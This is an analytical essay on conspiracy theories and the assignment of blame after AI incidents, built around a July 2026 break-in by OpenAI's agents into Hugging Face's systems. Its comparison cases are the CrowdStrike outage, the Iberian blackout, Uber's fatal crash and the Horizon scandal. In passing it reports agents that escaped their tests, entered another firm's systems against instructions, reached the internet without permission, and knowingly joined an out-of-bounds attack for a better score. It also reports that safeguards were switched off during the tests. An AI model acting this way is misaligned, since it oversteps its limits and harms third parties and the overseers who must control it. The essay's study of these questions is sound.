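The theory that OpenAI staged the break-in requires more plotters as more people examine the incident. Somebody at OpenAI would have had to plan it, and the staff who ran the tests would have had to join in or fail to notice. Hugging Face's managers would either have lied when they reported a crime to the police or have been victims of a deliberate crime. The outside reviewers would have been either fooled or complicit. A particularist would reject the theory more directly, because nobody has found a plan or an accomplice.

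A plot is harder to keep secret when more people are involved. If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of revealing a secret within a year, and they act independently, the secret survives the year with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an invented *p* of 2 percent, that probability is 0.82 for ten people and about 1 in 24,000 for 500. This calculation overstates how quickly plots are exposed, because real employees are kept quiet by the same contracts and loyalties rather than acting independently, and because a leak exposes a plot only if people believe it. Even so, a stunt involving hundreds of people would be hard to keep secret.

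Some people who call an incident a publicity stunt probably mean only that the company exploited a real accident to advertise its models. That can be true without any secret plan, even if the accident horrified the company's own engineers. A poll that offers "publicity stunt" as an answer will count these people together with those who think the company staged the incident.

Keeley's argument is much weaker against the theory that a company is hiding something worse. Leaving an event out of a report takes only a few people, and honest, competent outside reviewers who examined a limited period may never come across it. OpenAI's confirmation in September of an earlier episode also gives a particularist some evidence that the company omits things. But "something worse" is too vague for any disclosure to refute, whereas a claim that agents entered another firm's systems in May could be checked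 against that firm's records. If believers respond to each newly disclosed episode by saying that the real one is worse still, the theory has started to grow in the way Keeley described.

### Why people infer plots

Proportionality bias, the tendency to think that a large effect must have a large cause, is the most familiar psychological explanation of conspiracy belief. In *The Popularity of Conspiracy Theories of Presidential Assassination*, McCauley and Jacques (1979) found that students thought a plot more likely when a gunman had killed a president than when he had shot and missed, but they doubted that this was a bias. If people believe that plots succeed more often than lone gunmen do, a death is evidence of a plot. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the gunman had accomplices, and that plots kill their target 30% of the time and lone gunmen 10% of the time. By Bayes'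 rule, the probability of a plot should rise to 43% if the president dies and fall to 16% if he survives.

Heavy damage in an AI incident is evidence of sabotage only to the extent that sabotage does more damage than accidents do, and an accident in software that runs on millions of machines can do as much harm as any attack.

Leman and Cinnirella, in *A major event has a major cause*, gave 64 people one of four versions of a story about an attack on an imaginary president. Those who read that the president died were more likely to endorse a conspiracy explanation than those who read that he survived. Participants' belief in real conspiracy theories did not affect this inference, so most people may be prone to it. But the experiment was very small, with about 16 readers per version. In his doctoral thesis, Brotherton (2013) predicted that the same bias would affect how people explained new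 events, but his data did not support this.

A more specific hypothesis is that people compare the size of an event with the size of its official cause. Dore's project page *Conspiracy theories* summarises two experiments in which the psychologist Andy Vonasch tested this. People were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about invented major events when the official cause was small, because they didn't believe that cause. Popular theories on Reddit showed the same pattern. If the result is sound, an AI company that attributes a disaster to one wrong setting should expect disbelief even when it is telling the truth.

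Worse events may increase conspiracy belief mainly among people who feel close to the victims. In *When Consequence Size Predicts Belief in Conspiracy Theories*, van Prooijen and van Dijk (2014) varied how bad an event was and whether participants took the perspective of the people it affected. Worse consequences led to more conspiracy belief mainly among those who did, apparently because they felt a stronger need to make sense of the event. If so, a fatal AI incident should produce more talk of plots in the victims' own country than elsewhere.

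Another proposed cause is a tendency to see intention where there may be none. In *Intention Seekers*, Brotherton and French (2015) asked people to imagine ambiguous actions and judge whether they were deliberate. People who saw more intention also endorsed more conspiracy theories, but the studies were correlational, so they can't show which tendency produces the other. The studies also built on an earlier claim that people automatically read actions as intentional and have to correct themselves, which at least one attempt had failed to replicate. Brotherton and French also found that conspiracy believers attributed human qualities to animals and objects more readily. People do this with AI systems more than with most machines, so the people quickest to suspect the company may also be quick to believe that its model meant to do harm.

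The evidence that feeling a loss of control makes people see plots has weakened considerably. Whitson and Galinsky (2008), in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, reported six experiments in which people who felt less control saw more patterns that weren't there, including conspiracies in ambiguous stories. *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* describes six later studies, all online, most of which asked some participants to recall times when they had felt out of control. These participants were no more likely to believe conspiracy theories than people who recalled neutral memories or nothing at all. The pooled effect did not differ reliably from zero, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. A separate meta-analysis by Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020) also found little overall effect. A short memory exercise is much milder than a blackout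 or a disaster, so these results don't rule out an effect of real helplessness, but that effect is too uncertain to support a forecast about AI incidents.

Differences between people are easier to demonstrate. In *Speaking (Un-)Truth to Power*, Imhoff and Bruder (2014) measured conspiracy mentality, the general readiness to explain events by secret plots of the powerful. It was stable over time and distinct from other broad political attitudes, and people who scored high on it disliked powerful groups in particular. AI companies are an obvious target because they are wealthy and have access to governments. Since the trait is stable, it can help predict who will believe in a plot after an incident, but it can't explain why one incident produces more such beliefs than another.

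### When the suspect is an AI

RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023), a commentary by the behavioural scientist Douglas Yeung, predicted that AI would attract conspiracy theories because nobody can fully explain its outputs, distrusted elites build it, and foreign rivals could spread rumours about it. These reasons were sensible, but the forecast is hard to test because it did not specify which events would set off which theories. Yeung recommended that experts prepare counternarratives before the theories took hold, stress scientific consensus, and warn people when they encounter false claims. One counternarrative he proposed was to present AI as a technology that spreads to everyone, like the personal computer, instead of one that private firms control. This would serve a distrusted company badly, because private firms do control the most capable models and an audience that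 already distrusts them would notice.

Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) later tested what Yeung had guessed. In *Suspicious of AI?*, they surveyed 300 people about AI and about conspiracy theories in which the plotters were either powerful humans or AI systems. People who thought AI could operate without human help believed more of these theories (a correlation of 0.32), and people who thought its interests matched those of humans believed fewer (−0.19). In two experiments with 400 participants each, the researchers described an AI system for shopping or banking as more or less autonomous, and as more or less aligned with its users' interests. Greater autonomy and poorer alignment both increased conspiracy belief. The shopping experiment gave the same result with 400 American and 397 Chinese participants. In most cases, these effects seemed to arise because the descriptions made AI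 look like a threat to society.

People who believed in plots by humans using AI also tended to believe in plots by AI itself. The correlation was 0.78, high enough that Zhao and colleagues treated the two beliefs as one attitude. These results suggest that the same people will suspect both a company's model and its managers, so blaming the model may not draw suspicion away from the managers. However, the experiments used everyday products and no accident had occurred, so it remains a guess that people would respond this way to "the model acted on its own" after a break-in.

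The survey found no correlation (0.00) between how transparent people considered AI and conspiracy belief. It measured transparency by asking whether ordinary people can understand an AI's decisions. A company could make its models easier to understand and still conceal every incident they caused, so this result is not evidence against openness about incidents.

In *Dark Future*, Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire on AI conspiracy beliefs with 788 Turkish volunteers, with an average age of 25. Scores rose with general conspiracy belief and with anxiety about AI. But one of the statements they drafted was that AI systems will surpass human intelligence and eventually become capable of ruling humans. A person can accept this forecast without believing in a secret plan, and some AI researchers do. Such questionnaires may therefore record worry about AI as belief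 in a conspiracy.

### Two failures that drew claims of sabotage

On 19 July 2024, the American security firm CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The update affected more than 8.5 million devices and disrupted hospitals and emergency telephone lines, according to a letter from US Senator Grassley (2024) demanding answers from the company.

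Claims of a plot began the same day. According to an agency report on NDTV, some people on social media announced the start of a third world war, and others accused the World Economic Forum, which had published a video warning of a cyberattack that would spread like Covid. Quartz reported that the activist Laura Loomer found it "weird" that the outage coincided with Donald Trump's acceptance of the Republican nomination, and that she noted a CrowdStrike executive had worked for the FBI. PolitiFact's *No, Bill Gates didn’t cause July 19 worldwide IT outage* corrected posts that blamed the founder of Microsoft, one of which tied the outage to the attempt on Trump's life six days earlier. The date, the old video and the executive's past job are errant data in Keeley's sense.

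The cause was a defective file. CrowdStrike's chief executive acknowledged the problem at once, and five days later the company blamed a bug that had let bad data through to customers' computers, according to Fortune's *CrowdStrike blames ‘undetected error’ for outage that grounded thousands of flights* (2024). The agency report on NDTV said the chief executive's assurances did little to stop the theories spreading. They may not have slowed the posts, but no published poll seems to have measured how many people believed the theories. Negligence was also an easier charge to make against the company. In NYU's *What caused the CrowdStrike-Microsoft global tech outage?*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos called it negligent for sending an untested update to millions of machines at once.

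On 28 April 2025, most of Spain and Portugal lost electricity. The next day, a judge at the Audiencia Nacional (2025), Spain's national court, opened an investigation because the cause was unknown and cyberterrorism was one possibility. Euronews (2025) reported that Spain's prime minister also refused to rule out a cyberattack. Spaniards who suspected sabotage that week were considering an explanation that both the government and a court had left open.

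A state poll published on 3 May found that 46.2 percent of people in the affected parts of Spain thought an accident or a failure of the electrical system had caused the blackout, while 26.6 percent thought it was a deliberate act, such as a cyberattack (CIS, *88.2% positively valued civic behavior during the blackout*, 2025). In the same poll, 59.6 percent found the government's information on the day insufficient, and of those, 38.4 percent had wanted to know more about the causes. False theories were still circulating on 9 May, when Jones reviewed them in *Sanctions, sabotage and a solar flare* (2025), and no official cause had been confirmed.

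Climate Action Against Disinformation (CAAD), a coalition of campaign groups, tracked online explanations for the blackout. Its *Data Monitor May 2025* (2025) found that in Spanish and Portuguese, posts blaming the two governments came first. Posts blaming renewable energy increased later that day, attracted far more engagement, and peaked between 12 and 24 hours after the blackout began. They seemed to follow English-language media and accounts that were already critical of renewable energy.

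CAAD then surveyed 1,200 people in each of Spain and Britain on 15 July, after the Spanish government had attributed the blackout to multiple technical failures and ruled out a cyberattack. Respondents could choose as many causes as they liked.

| Cause chosen | Spain | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity to control voltage on the grid | 43% | 30% |
| Over-reliance on renewable energy | 36% | 22% |
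| A cyberattack | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| An experiment on the grid that went wrong | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| The Spanish government testing ways to control the population | 14% | 6% |
| A rare atmospheric phenomenon | 7% | 20% |
| Don't know | 8% | 33% |

CAAD's *Iberian Blackout Polling* (2025) emphasizes that 70 percent of Spaniards and 60 percent of Britons believed at least one false narrative. These figures are a poor measure of belief in plots because the false narratives included over-reliance on renewables and freak weather, neither of which involves a conspiracy. The most popular false explanation came from an existing political argument, and half of voters for Vox, a far-right Spanish party, accepted it. Vox voters were also the most likely to suspect that the blackout was a population-control test, at 27 percent.

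Spaniards were more than twice as likely as Britons to suspect their government of such a test. That fits van Prooijen and van Dijk's finding about people close to the victims, but Spaniards may simply have trusted their own government less, and many more Britons had no view. The share blaming a cyberattack appears to have fallen since May, but the two polls used different questions and samples, so the fall may not be real.

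The inquiries found no plot. In March 2026, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member panel chaired by experts from two unaffected operators. The panel described many interacting technical factors, including gaps in voltage control, that together caused voltages to rise quickly and power stations to disconnect one after another. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) pointed out that too much renewable energy was not the cause. The Spanish judge closed the sabotage case after finding not even a minimal indication of sabotage, as Ara's *Causes of the power outage* reported.

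The two failures differed most in who could check the official explanation. Technicians at the affected organisations could find CrowdStrike's bad file on their own machines and watch the computers recover after removing it. Grid operators and power companies held the data that explained the blackout, and the final report took almost eleven months. A failure inside an AI laboratory is as hard for outsiders to check as the blackout was, or harder, because a single company may hold nearly all the records.

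### How firmly people believe it

Most people probably have no settled theory about events like these, but a survey can make it look as if they do. In *Conspiracy Theories and the Paranoid Style(s) of Mass Opinion*, Oliver and Wood (2014) made up a theory that the American government was promoting energy-saving light bulbs because their light makes people more obedient. About one in ten Americans agreed with it, though they can't have believed it before they were asked.

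Some respondents also answer questions without reading them. The first experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), on whether conversations with an AI reduce conspiracy beliefs, included an attention check that told people to select two particular news websites. About a fifth of the sample failed it. If a fifth of the people in a poll chose at random between "true" and "false", a theory that no attentive person believed would still appear to have 10 percent support, about the level of several of the blackout theories.

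Polls can reduce this problem by asking about awareness, belief and action separately. *The "recognition," "belief," and "action" regarding conspiracy theories* (2025) asked people in Japan and the United States whether they had heard of each theory before asking whether they believed it, and let them answer "don't know." It then asked only those who believed at least one theory whether they had shared it or acted on it. A poll about an AI incident that skipped these steps would group people who had never heard of the incident with people who had spent weeks posting about it.

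A single conversation can also strengthen or weaken people's stated belief in a conspiracy, which suggests that such beliefs are closer to guesses than convictions. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) studied conspiracy theories about an assassination attempt while they were still forming. Half of the participants talked to a chatbot that used evidence to argue against a conspiracy, a quarter read a list of 15 facts, and a quarter debated with the chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions. The evidence-based conversation could reduce belief. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that chatbots can also increase it.

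Such beliefs can still do harm. RAND's forecast cites the attacks on mobile-phone towers in Britain by people who believed 5G had spread Covid, and a few committed believers are enough for that. Even mild suspicion can affect how a person hears the next official statement. Surveys exaggerate how many people have adopted a conspiracy theory, but they may give a fair idea of how many are open to one.

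### Which incidents should produce which explanation

These findings support some predictions about AI incidents. Each describes how an explanation's popularity would change if one feature were present and the others stayed the same.

| Feature of the incident | Explanations it should favour | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, especially with a trivial official cause | A hostile attack; a hidden worse event | Leman and Cinnirella; the experiments Dore describes; one failed prediction in Brotherton's thesis | Low to moderate |
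| A long delay before anyone confirms the cause | A hostile attack at first, then whatever suits an existing political quarrel | The Iberian blackout | Moderate |
| A clear beneficiary, or suspicious timing | A publicity stunt | Claims after the CrowdStrike outage; no experiment | Low |
| Secrecy, above all an omission that outsiders discover | A hidden worse event | Keeley's argument; Bayes' rule | Moderate to high |
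| A model that seems highly autonomous | The model acted against its makers' intentions; also plots by the company | Zhao and colleagues | Moderate |
| A cause that many outsiders can check for themselves | An ordinary failure; negligence | Contrast between the two outages | Low to moderate |

Deaths should matter most to people who identify with the victims. They will also increase anger at the company, and many people may express that anger by accusing it of negligence, without suspecting a plot. Delay probably matters because other people offer explanations while the public waits. In Spain, these people included a judge and a prime minister as well as anonymous accounts, and the most successful explanation was one that a political movement already wanted to promote. After an AI incident, the explanations that already have supporters would be that laboratories are competing recklessly and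 that companies exaggerate to get attention. A long silence should therefore help claims of negligence or a publicity stunt more than claims of a more exotic plot.

The prediction about beneficiaries has the weakest support. Nearly every large event benefits somebody, and people who dislike the beneficiary will notice first. Pollsters could test the prediction fairly by asking separately about an incident in the week of a product launch and a similar incident in a quiet week.

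Suppose the cause of a fatal incident was confirmed quickly and many independent engineers reproduced it, yet as many people believed in a plot as after an incident that stayed unexplained for months. That would count clearly against the predictions. It would suggest that delay and checkability matter little, and that conspiracy mentality probably explains most of the variation in belief.

The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, and the public learned within five days whose models were responsible, so the theory that a hostile attacker did it should have faded quickly after 21 July. The company that made them had an obvious interest in advertising what its models could do, and it held most of the evidence. The remaining conspiracy theories should therefore have been that it staged the incident or that it was hiding something worse. The second theory should have gained ground after the September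 disclosure. People with no explanation should have been the largest group.

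## Blame: the machine, the company or the person nearby

People can accept the same explanation of an AI incident and still blame different parties for it. For example, everyone may agree that a model broke into another firm's systems against its instructions, but some will blame the model, some the company that built it, and some the engineer who saw an alert and let the test continue. Whom people blame influences who loses a job, who pays and what lawmakers try to control.

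### Cause, responsibility, blame and liability

A cause is whatever brought an event about, whether or not anyone was at fault. A forest fire can cause a family to lose its home, but people don't think the fire deserves punishment. Responsibility is a duty to answer for an event and usually comes with a role, so a ship's captain is responsible for a collision even if they were asleep when it happened. Blame is a moral judgment against someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes it as a response to something bad about a person or their behaviour. The response can include beliefs, emotions and sanctions. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to face punishment.

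A manufacturer may owe compensation for a defective product even if nobody there was careless, and a company may deserve blame for legal conduct. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) divides liability for AI among human parties: product liability for designers and developers, negligence for institutions that deploy a system, and contributory negligence for users. AI agents make this division harder to apply. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the law was unclear on whether OpenAI's agents counted as an extension of the company or as separate entities.

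Blame also differs from the judgment that an act was wrong. *Mental states* (Kupfer, 2026) summarises experiments in which people judged wrongness mainly by what someone wanted and believed, but gave much more weight to the outcome when they assigned blame. If agents escaped from two laboratories in the same way and only one group reached a hospital's systems, both laboratories would have acted equally wrongly, but people would blame the one whose agents reached the hospital far more, partly because observers infer greater carelessness from greater harm. A company will therefore look more negligent after a fatal AI incident than after a harmless one, even if its precautions were identical.

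### From a bad event to blame

The path model, from *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014), is a detailed account of how people arrive at blame by answering a series of questions. Someone who finds a scratch on their car asks whether an agent, meaning a person or a group, caused it. If a falling branch did, the owner may be angry but has nobody to blame. If a neighbour did, the owner asks whether it was on purpose.

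If the neighbour scratched the car on purpose, the owner considers why. Squeezing past it to reach an injured child would excuse the damage, while spite would increase the blame. If the scratch was an accident, the owner instead asks whether the neighbour should have prevented it (obligation) and could have prevented it (capacity). Capacity includes being able to foresee the event as well as being physically able to stop it. People blame someone for an accident only if they think that person had both the obligation and the capacity to prevent it.

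This order is only a default. People who hear of a school shooting don't stop to ask whether it was intentional, because the news already tells them. Malle and colleagues also held that blame, unlike anger or a judgment of wrongness, needs grounds. A person can call an act "just wrong" without explaining why, but it sounds odd to say that someone deserves blame without being able to give a reason. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the model, adds that communities set standards of evidence for blame because unjustified blame is harmful. When a company holds most of the evidence, outsiders have to base their blame on what they can see, such as a person's job title or an earlier warning that reached the press.

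Evidence for the individual steps is good, though uneven. Studies in several cultures found that people blame intentional violations more than accidents, and children do so by about the age of five. Capacity also affects blame. In one experiment, readers blamed a driver more for a freak accident after the story highlighted the option of wearing a seat belt. Few studies had tested obligation directly, because most stories gave the agent an obvious duty. The few that did found that people in senior positions were blamed more for the same outcome.

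Critics have mainly disputed the order in which the model says people make these judgments. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argued that judgments of blame and cause may influence each other repeatedly, so that someone who already blames a company becomes more ready to think it caused the harm. The effect of severe outcomes on perceived negligence is also hard to explain if people make these judgments in a fixed order. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, suggested that victim blaming may be an exception to models of this kind. Malle and colleagues' model could explain some victim blaming, since people who dwell on what a victim might have done differently come to think the victim could have prevented the attack. The model is probably more reliable as a list of the reasons people will give for blame than as a description of the order in which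 they think.

### Four parties to one break-in

The answers to the questions differ for each party to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI both developed the models and ran the test, so "operator" here means the staff who managed the test and dealt with alerts.

| Question | Model | Developer | Operator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it cause the event? | Yes, directly | Yes, by building the model and designing the test | Yes, by letting the test continue | At most by leaving a gap in the rules |
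| Was it intentional? | Apparently | The break-in was not; switching off some safeguards was | The break-in was not; resuming the tests was | No |
| Were the reasons good? | No: a better score, and helping other agents | Arguable: to measure what the models could do | Depends on what staff knew on 7 July | Does not arise |
| Should it have prevented the event? | Does not arise | Yes | Yes, within the staff's authority | Only if the law gave it that task |
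| Could it have prevented the event? | Does not arise | Probably, given the earlier signals | Perhaps | Hardly, without access to the tests |

Whether the model belongs in the table at all is disputed. Malle and colleagues held that an agent can be blamed only if it understands norms and can adjust its behaviour to them. The outside inquiry found that OpenAI's agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined in, which seems to meet a modest version of this requirement. Killoran and Park disagree, because they think AI systems lack moral understanding and can't make amends. The practical objection to blaming a model is stronger. Blame regulates human behaviour because people care about their standing with others. Retraining or withdrawing a model is the developer's decision, so criticism has to reach the developer to bring it about.

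How people judge the developer depends largely on which event they start from. Those who start from the break-in will see an accident and ask what OpenAI could have prevented, while those who start from the decision to switch off safeguards will see a deliberate act and ask whether the reason was good enough. Both descriptions are accurate. People who see an accident will blame the company less, unless they also know that in late May its staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. Malle and colleagues noted that knowledge of a risk can strengthen the obligation to guard against it.

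The operator's staff had less power than the company, and it is unclear how much of the danger any one of them could see. Regulators are even harder to blame for this incident, because the state reporting laws may not have covered it and no agency could see the tests. Most Americans already thought the government had done too little about AI, but that complaint should be directed at the legislators who decide what regulators may do.

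### Experiments on blaming machines

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) studied whom people blame when a human and an automated car share the driving and a pedestrian dies. In their hypothetical cases, one driver steered while the other monitored and could intervene. Participants rated each driver, in most of the studies on both blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. Some rated the car and others rated its manufacturer.

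When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver. In the first study, of 786 Americans, the mistake added about 64 points to the driver's blame rating, with no clear difference between human and machine drivers. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more. Awad and colleagues found this in every study, but the size of the gap in blame varied a great deal.

| Study | People | Material | Extra blame for the human when both drivers erred |
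|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786, recruited online | Short stories | 17 points |
| 2 | 382, recruited online | Short stories | 17 points |
| 3 | 389, recruited online | A choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 4 points |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 11 points |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the United States | Realistic newspaper articles | 3 points |

Awad and colleagues concluded that the public might underreact to faulty automation, and that juries might be too lenient toward carmakers. The direction of the effect is well supported, but a three-point difference in the best sample is a weak basis for predicting how juries will behave.

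Their comparison between types of car is more useful for AI incidents. A fully automated car or its maker received 75.6 points of blame. The figure fell to 59.5 when a human was supposed to be monitoring the same car, and to 48.5 when the human was driving and the machine was only monitoring. Putting a person in a position to intervene reduced the blame on the machine and its maker. OpenAI's agents worked for long periods with nobody approving each step, which resembles the fully automated car, so the company should expect to take nearly all the blame for what they did.

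Other experiments looked at harm without a physical accident. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about a technology firm that hired almost no women because of how it screened applications. Half read that an algorithm had given women lower ratings, and half that a human recruiter had. In the main test, with 770 people, average outrage was 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the recruiter. An initial sample of 240 had shown no reliable difference, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more people and then found a difference. Participants also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the recruiter, which statistically accounted for the gap in outrage.

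Among 155 workers at Norwegian technology firms, the ones who showed the gap were those who said they knew more about AI. Outrage at an algorithm also depended on who made it. In a study of 783 people, outrage was 5.85 out of 7 for a human recruiter and 5.52 for an algorithm of unstated origin. It rose to 5.83 when the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, and fell to 4.96 when it came from one known for treating them well. People seem to judge a machine partly by its maker's reputation, so an AI company that the public already thinks reckless can expect little protection from the fact that a machine did the harm.

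These figures measure outrage at the discrimination. The results for the company that used the algorithm were less clear. In a study of 458 people, before participants learned of any discrimination, they were angrier at a company that used an algorithm to screen applicants than at one that didn't (24 points against 11). Afterwards the figures were 64 and 60, too close to distinguish reliably. In another study, of 211 people, some participants were randomly assigned to compare two discriminating companies side by side, and they judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly (54 points against 60). Using an algorithm may slightly reduce the blame a company receives when people can compare it with a human offender, but this is weak evidence that it reduces blame in general.

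The explanation based on prejudice is also in doubt. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), reported four studies with 1,252 people that found the opposite. Participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. The conflict remains unresolved, though Bigman worked on both projects. It matters less for other kinds of AI incident, because motive is central to discrimination, while a death or a stolen password does the same damage whatever motive people attribute to the machine.

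Blame can also spread from one system to another. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) report 13 studies of failures in public services, with 3,724 participants. In one study, 205 people read that either an algorithm or a person in Arkansas had wrongly cut a disabled woman's care, then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make such errors in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was similar in a representative American sample of 300 and among 202 people who worked or had trained in technology.

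People generalised because they thought algorithms were much alike. In a further study of 502 people, that belief statistically accounted for the effect, while scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge made no difference. When Longoni and colleagues told participants that the algorithms had little in common, the effect disappeared.

Whether it is a mistake to distrust other AI systems after one fails depends on how alike the systems are. Two states' benefit calculators may have nothing in common except being called "algorithms". The leading AI companies train similar kinds of models and give them similar tests, and when Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement, it found three cases of its own. The break-in was therefore a fairly good reason to trust every AI laboratory less, but not a good reason to stop trusting the software that sorts the post.

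None of these experiments used agents that plan over many steps, write down their reasoning and exchange messages. Such agents seem more like people, which should make them easier to blame. They also do more without supervision, which should leave fewer humans to share the blame with the company. The simplest finding, that people blame whichever party visibly made the mistake, is the most likely to carry over to these agents.

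### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) used the term for a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the moral and legal blame when it fails. By taking the blame, that person protects the technology and the organisation behind it, whether or not anyone planned this.

Her leading example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which turned a minor fault into a major one. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, and the instrument the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the blocked filter that started the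 accident and had chosen not to shut the plant down. Newspapers attributed the accident to "human error", meaning error by the operators.

The operators did make a serious mistake, so the example shows that blame can have a basis and still be incomplete. Identifying a moral crumple zone requires showing that a person took more blame than their control over the outcome justified, while others with more control took less. Elish picked her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Experiments by Awad and colleagues provide some independent support, because the car and its maker received less blame when there was a human monitor.

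On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to Awad and colleagues, the car detected the need to brake a few seconds before the collision but did not brake, and the driver braked too late. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability in 2019. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

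Federal crash investigators concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. They also criticised how Uber assessed risks and supervised drivers, and found that the car's software, which only Uber could have changed, made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk. Uber had also recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, although boredom is a well-known hazard for anyone monitoring a machine that rarely fails.

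Elish's idea fits the criminal case, in which the only person to face punishment was the one with the least say over how the car worked. It fits the rest of the story less well. The driver could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. The crumple zone also protected Uber only in part. The company settled with members of the victim's family, Arizona's governor suspended its tests in the state, and the company later sold its self-driving division.

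In 1999, the British Post Office began introducing an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. The system showed shortfalls that many of the sub-postmasters who ran the branches could not explain. The Post Office demanded the money and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office had brought most of those cases itself. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in the software could have caused such shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the rest.

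The sub-postmasters are a stronger example than the driver in Tempe, because many of them had made no mistake. In the path model's terms, the Post Office held them to an obligation to balance their accounts, but they lacked the capacity to find a fault in software they could not inspect. The courts made this worse by presuming that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, when Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

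Bayes' rule shows how much depended on that presumption. Suppose that one sub-postmaster in 1,000 steals in a given year and that every theft produces a shortfall. If the software wrongly reports a shortfall at only one honest branch in a million, a shortfall makes theft 99.9 percent probable. If it does so at one honest branch in 200, the probability is about 17 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a jury could move from near-certainty of guilt to acquittal by changing only its view of the software. The strongest sign of a fault was that so many previously honest people seemed to have started stealing at once, which a court hearing one case at a time could not see.

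Horizon was an ordinary accounting program, and it could ruin people even if nobody thought of it as an agent. With AI systems, the danger of blaming the person nearby is greatest where someone formally approves what the software recommends. Killoran and Park discuss a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, in which the families of dead patients allege that an algorithm denied necessary care and that the company knew 90 percent of the algorithm's denials were wrong. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every decision. If a court accepted this defence but found the decisions indefensible, the reviewers would be the obvious people to blame.

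### What blame reveals

Killoran and Park accept that an AI system can't be responsible but argue that blaming one is worth studying as a sign of what went wrong. Critics often dismiss such blame as scapegoating, because it distracts from the people who designed and deployed the system. Killoran and Park sort complaints into three kinds. People who say they don't know how a system works are reporting a lack of transparency. Those who say that it overruled them, or that they couldn't change its decision, are reporting a loss of control. Condemnation, such as the complaint that a system should never have been able to do something, means that the system crossed a moral line.

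This proposal comes from an opinion article and would need testing against incidents whose causes investigators have established. The amount of blame is a poor signal because it rises with the severity of the harm, even when precautions were the same. People can also firmly blame the wrong party, as they did for years in the Horizon cases. The content of a complaint is more useful. If a clerk says "I couldn't change what it decided", an investigator can check that claim by examining the software. Hundreds of similar complaints from people who have never met are even stronger evidence, and the Post Office could have used them that way.

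### Does "rogue" excuse the maker?

Many people object when a company says that its model "went rogue", and commentators did so after the break-in in July 2026. Their argument has several steps, each of which needs its own evidence: the word presents the model as an agent with its own aims, listeners therefore blame the model, and the company takes less blame and faces milder consequences.

Descriptions can make software seem more like an agent. Bigman and colleagues told some of 737 participants that a hiring algorithm formed tastes and opinions like a human being, and told the others that it was a tool that performed calculations. The first description raised ratings of its human-likeness from 20 to 40 out of 100, and ratings of its prejudice from 46 to 60. Even then, participants thought the algorithm was much more like a machine than a person. The single word "rogue" would probably have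 less effect than a paragraph of such description.

It is much less clear that blaming the model relieves the company, because a person can hold both fully to blame. Participants in Awad and colleagues' studies gave similar ratings to a car and to the company that made it, which suggests that many people who blame a machine are thinking of its maker. Zhao and colleagues also found a strong link between suspicion of AI systems and suspicion of the people behind them, which supports this reading. In Bigman and colleagues' study, the human-like description made almost no difference to outrage (51.8 against 52.1). It led people to see more prejudice in the algorithm, which seems to have increased their outrage, but another effect of the description, perhaps a greater readiness to forgive, seems to have offset this. Bigman and colleagues did not ask about the company separately, so their study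 can't show whether blame moved from the company to the algorithm.

Calling the AI "rogue" also suggests that nobody could have prevented the incident. Forlini reports that at a security conference in August, OpenAI staff repeatedly stressed that the AI had done things the company "did not intend". If the harm was unintended, blame depends on whether the company had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. The same article quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, who was unsure why any leading laboratory wouldn't monitor its agents' logs constantly and called it "101 of agent monitoring". This criticism is about capacity, so OpenAI's lack of intent doesn't answer it.

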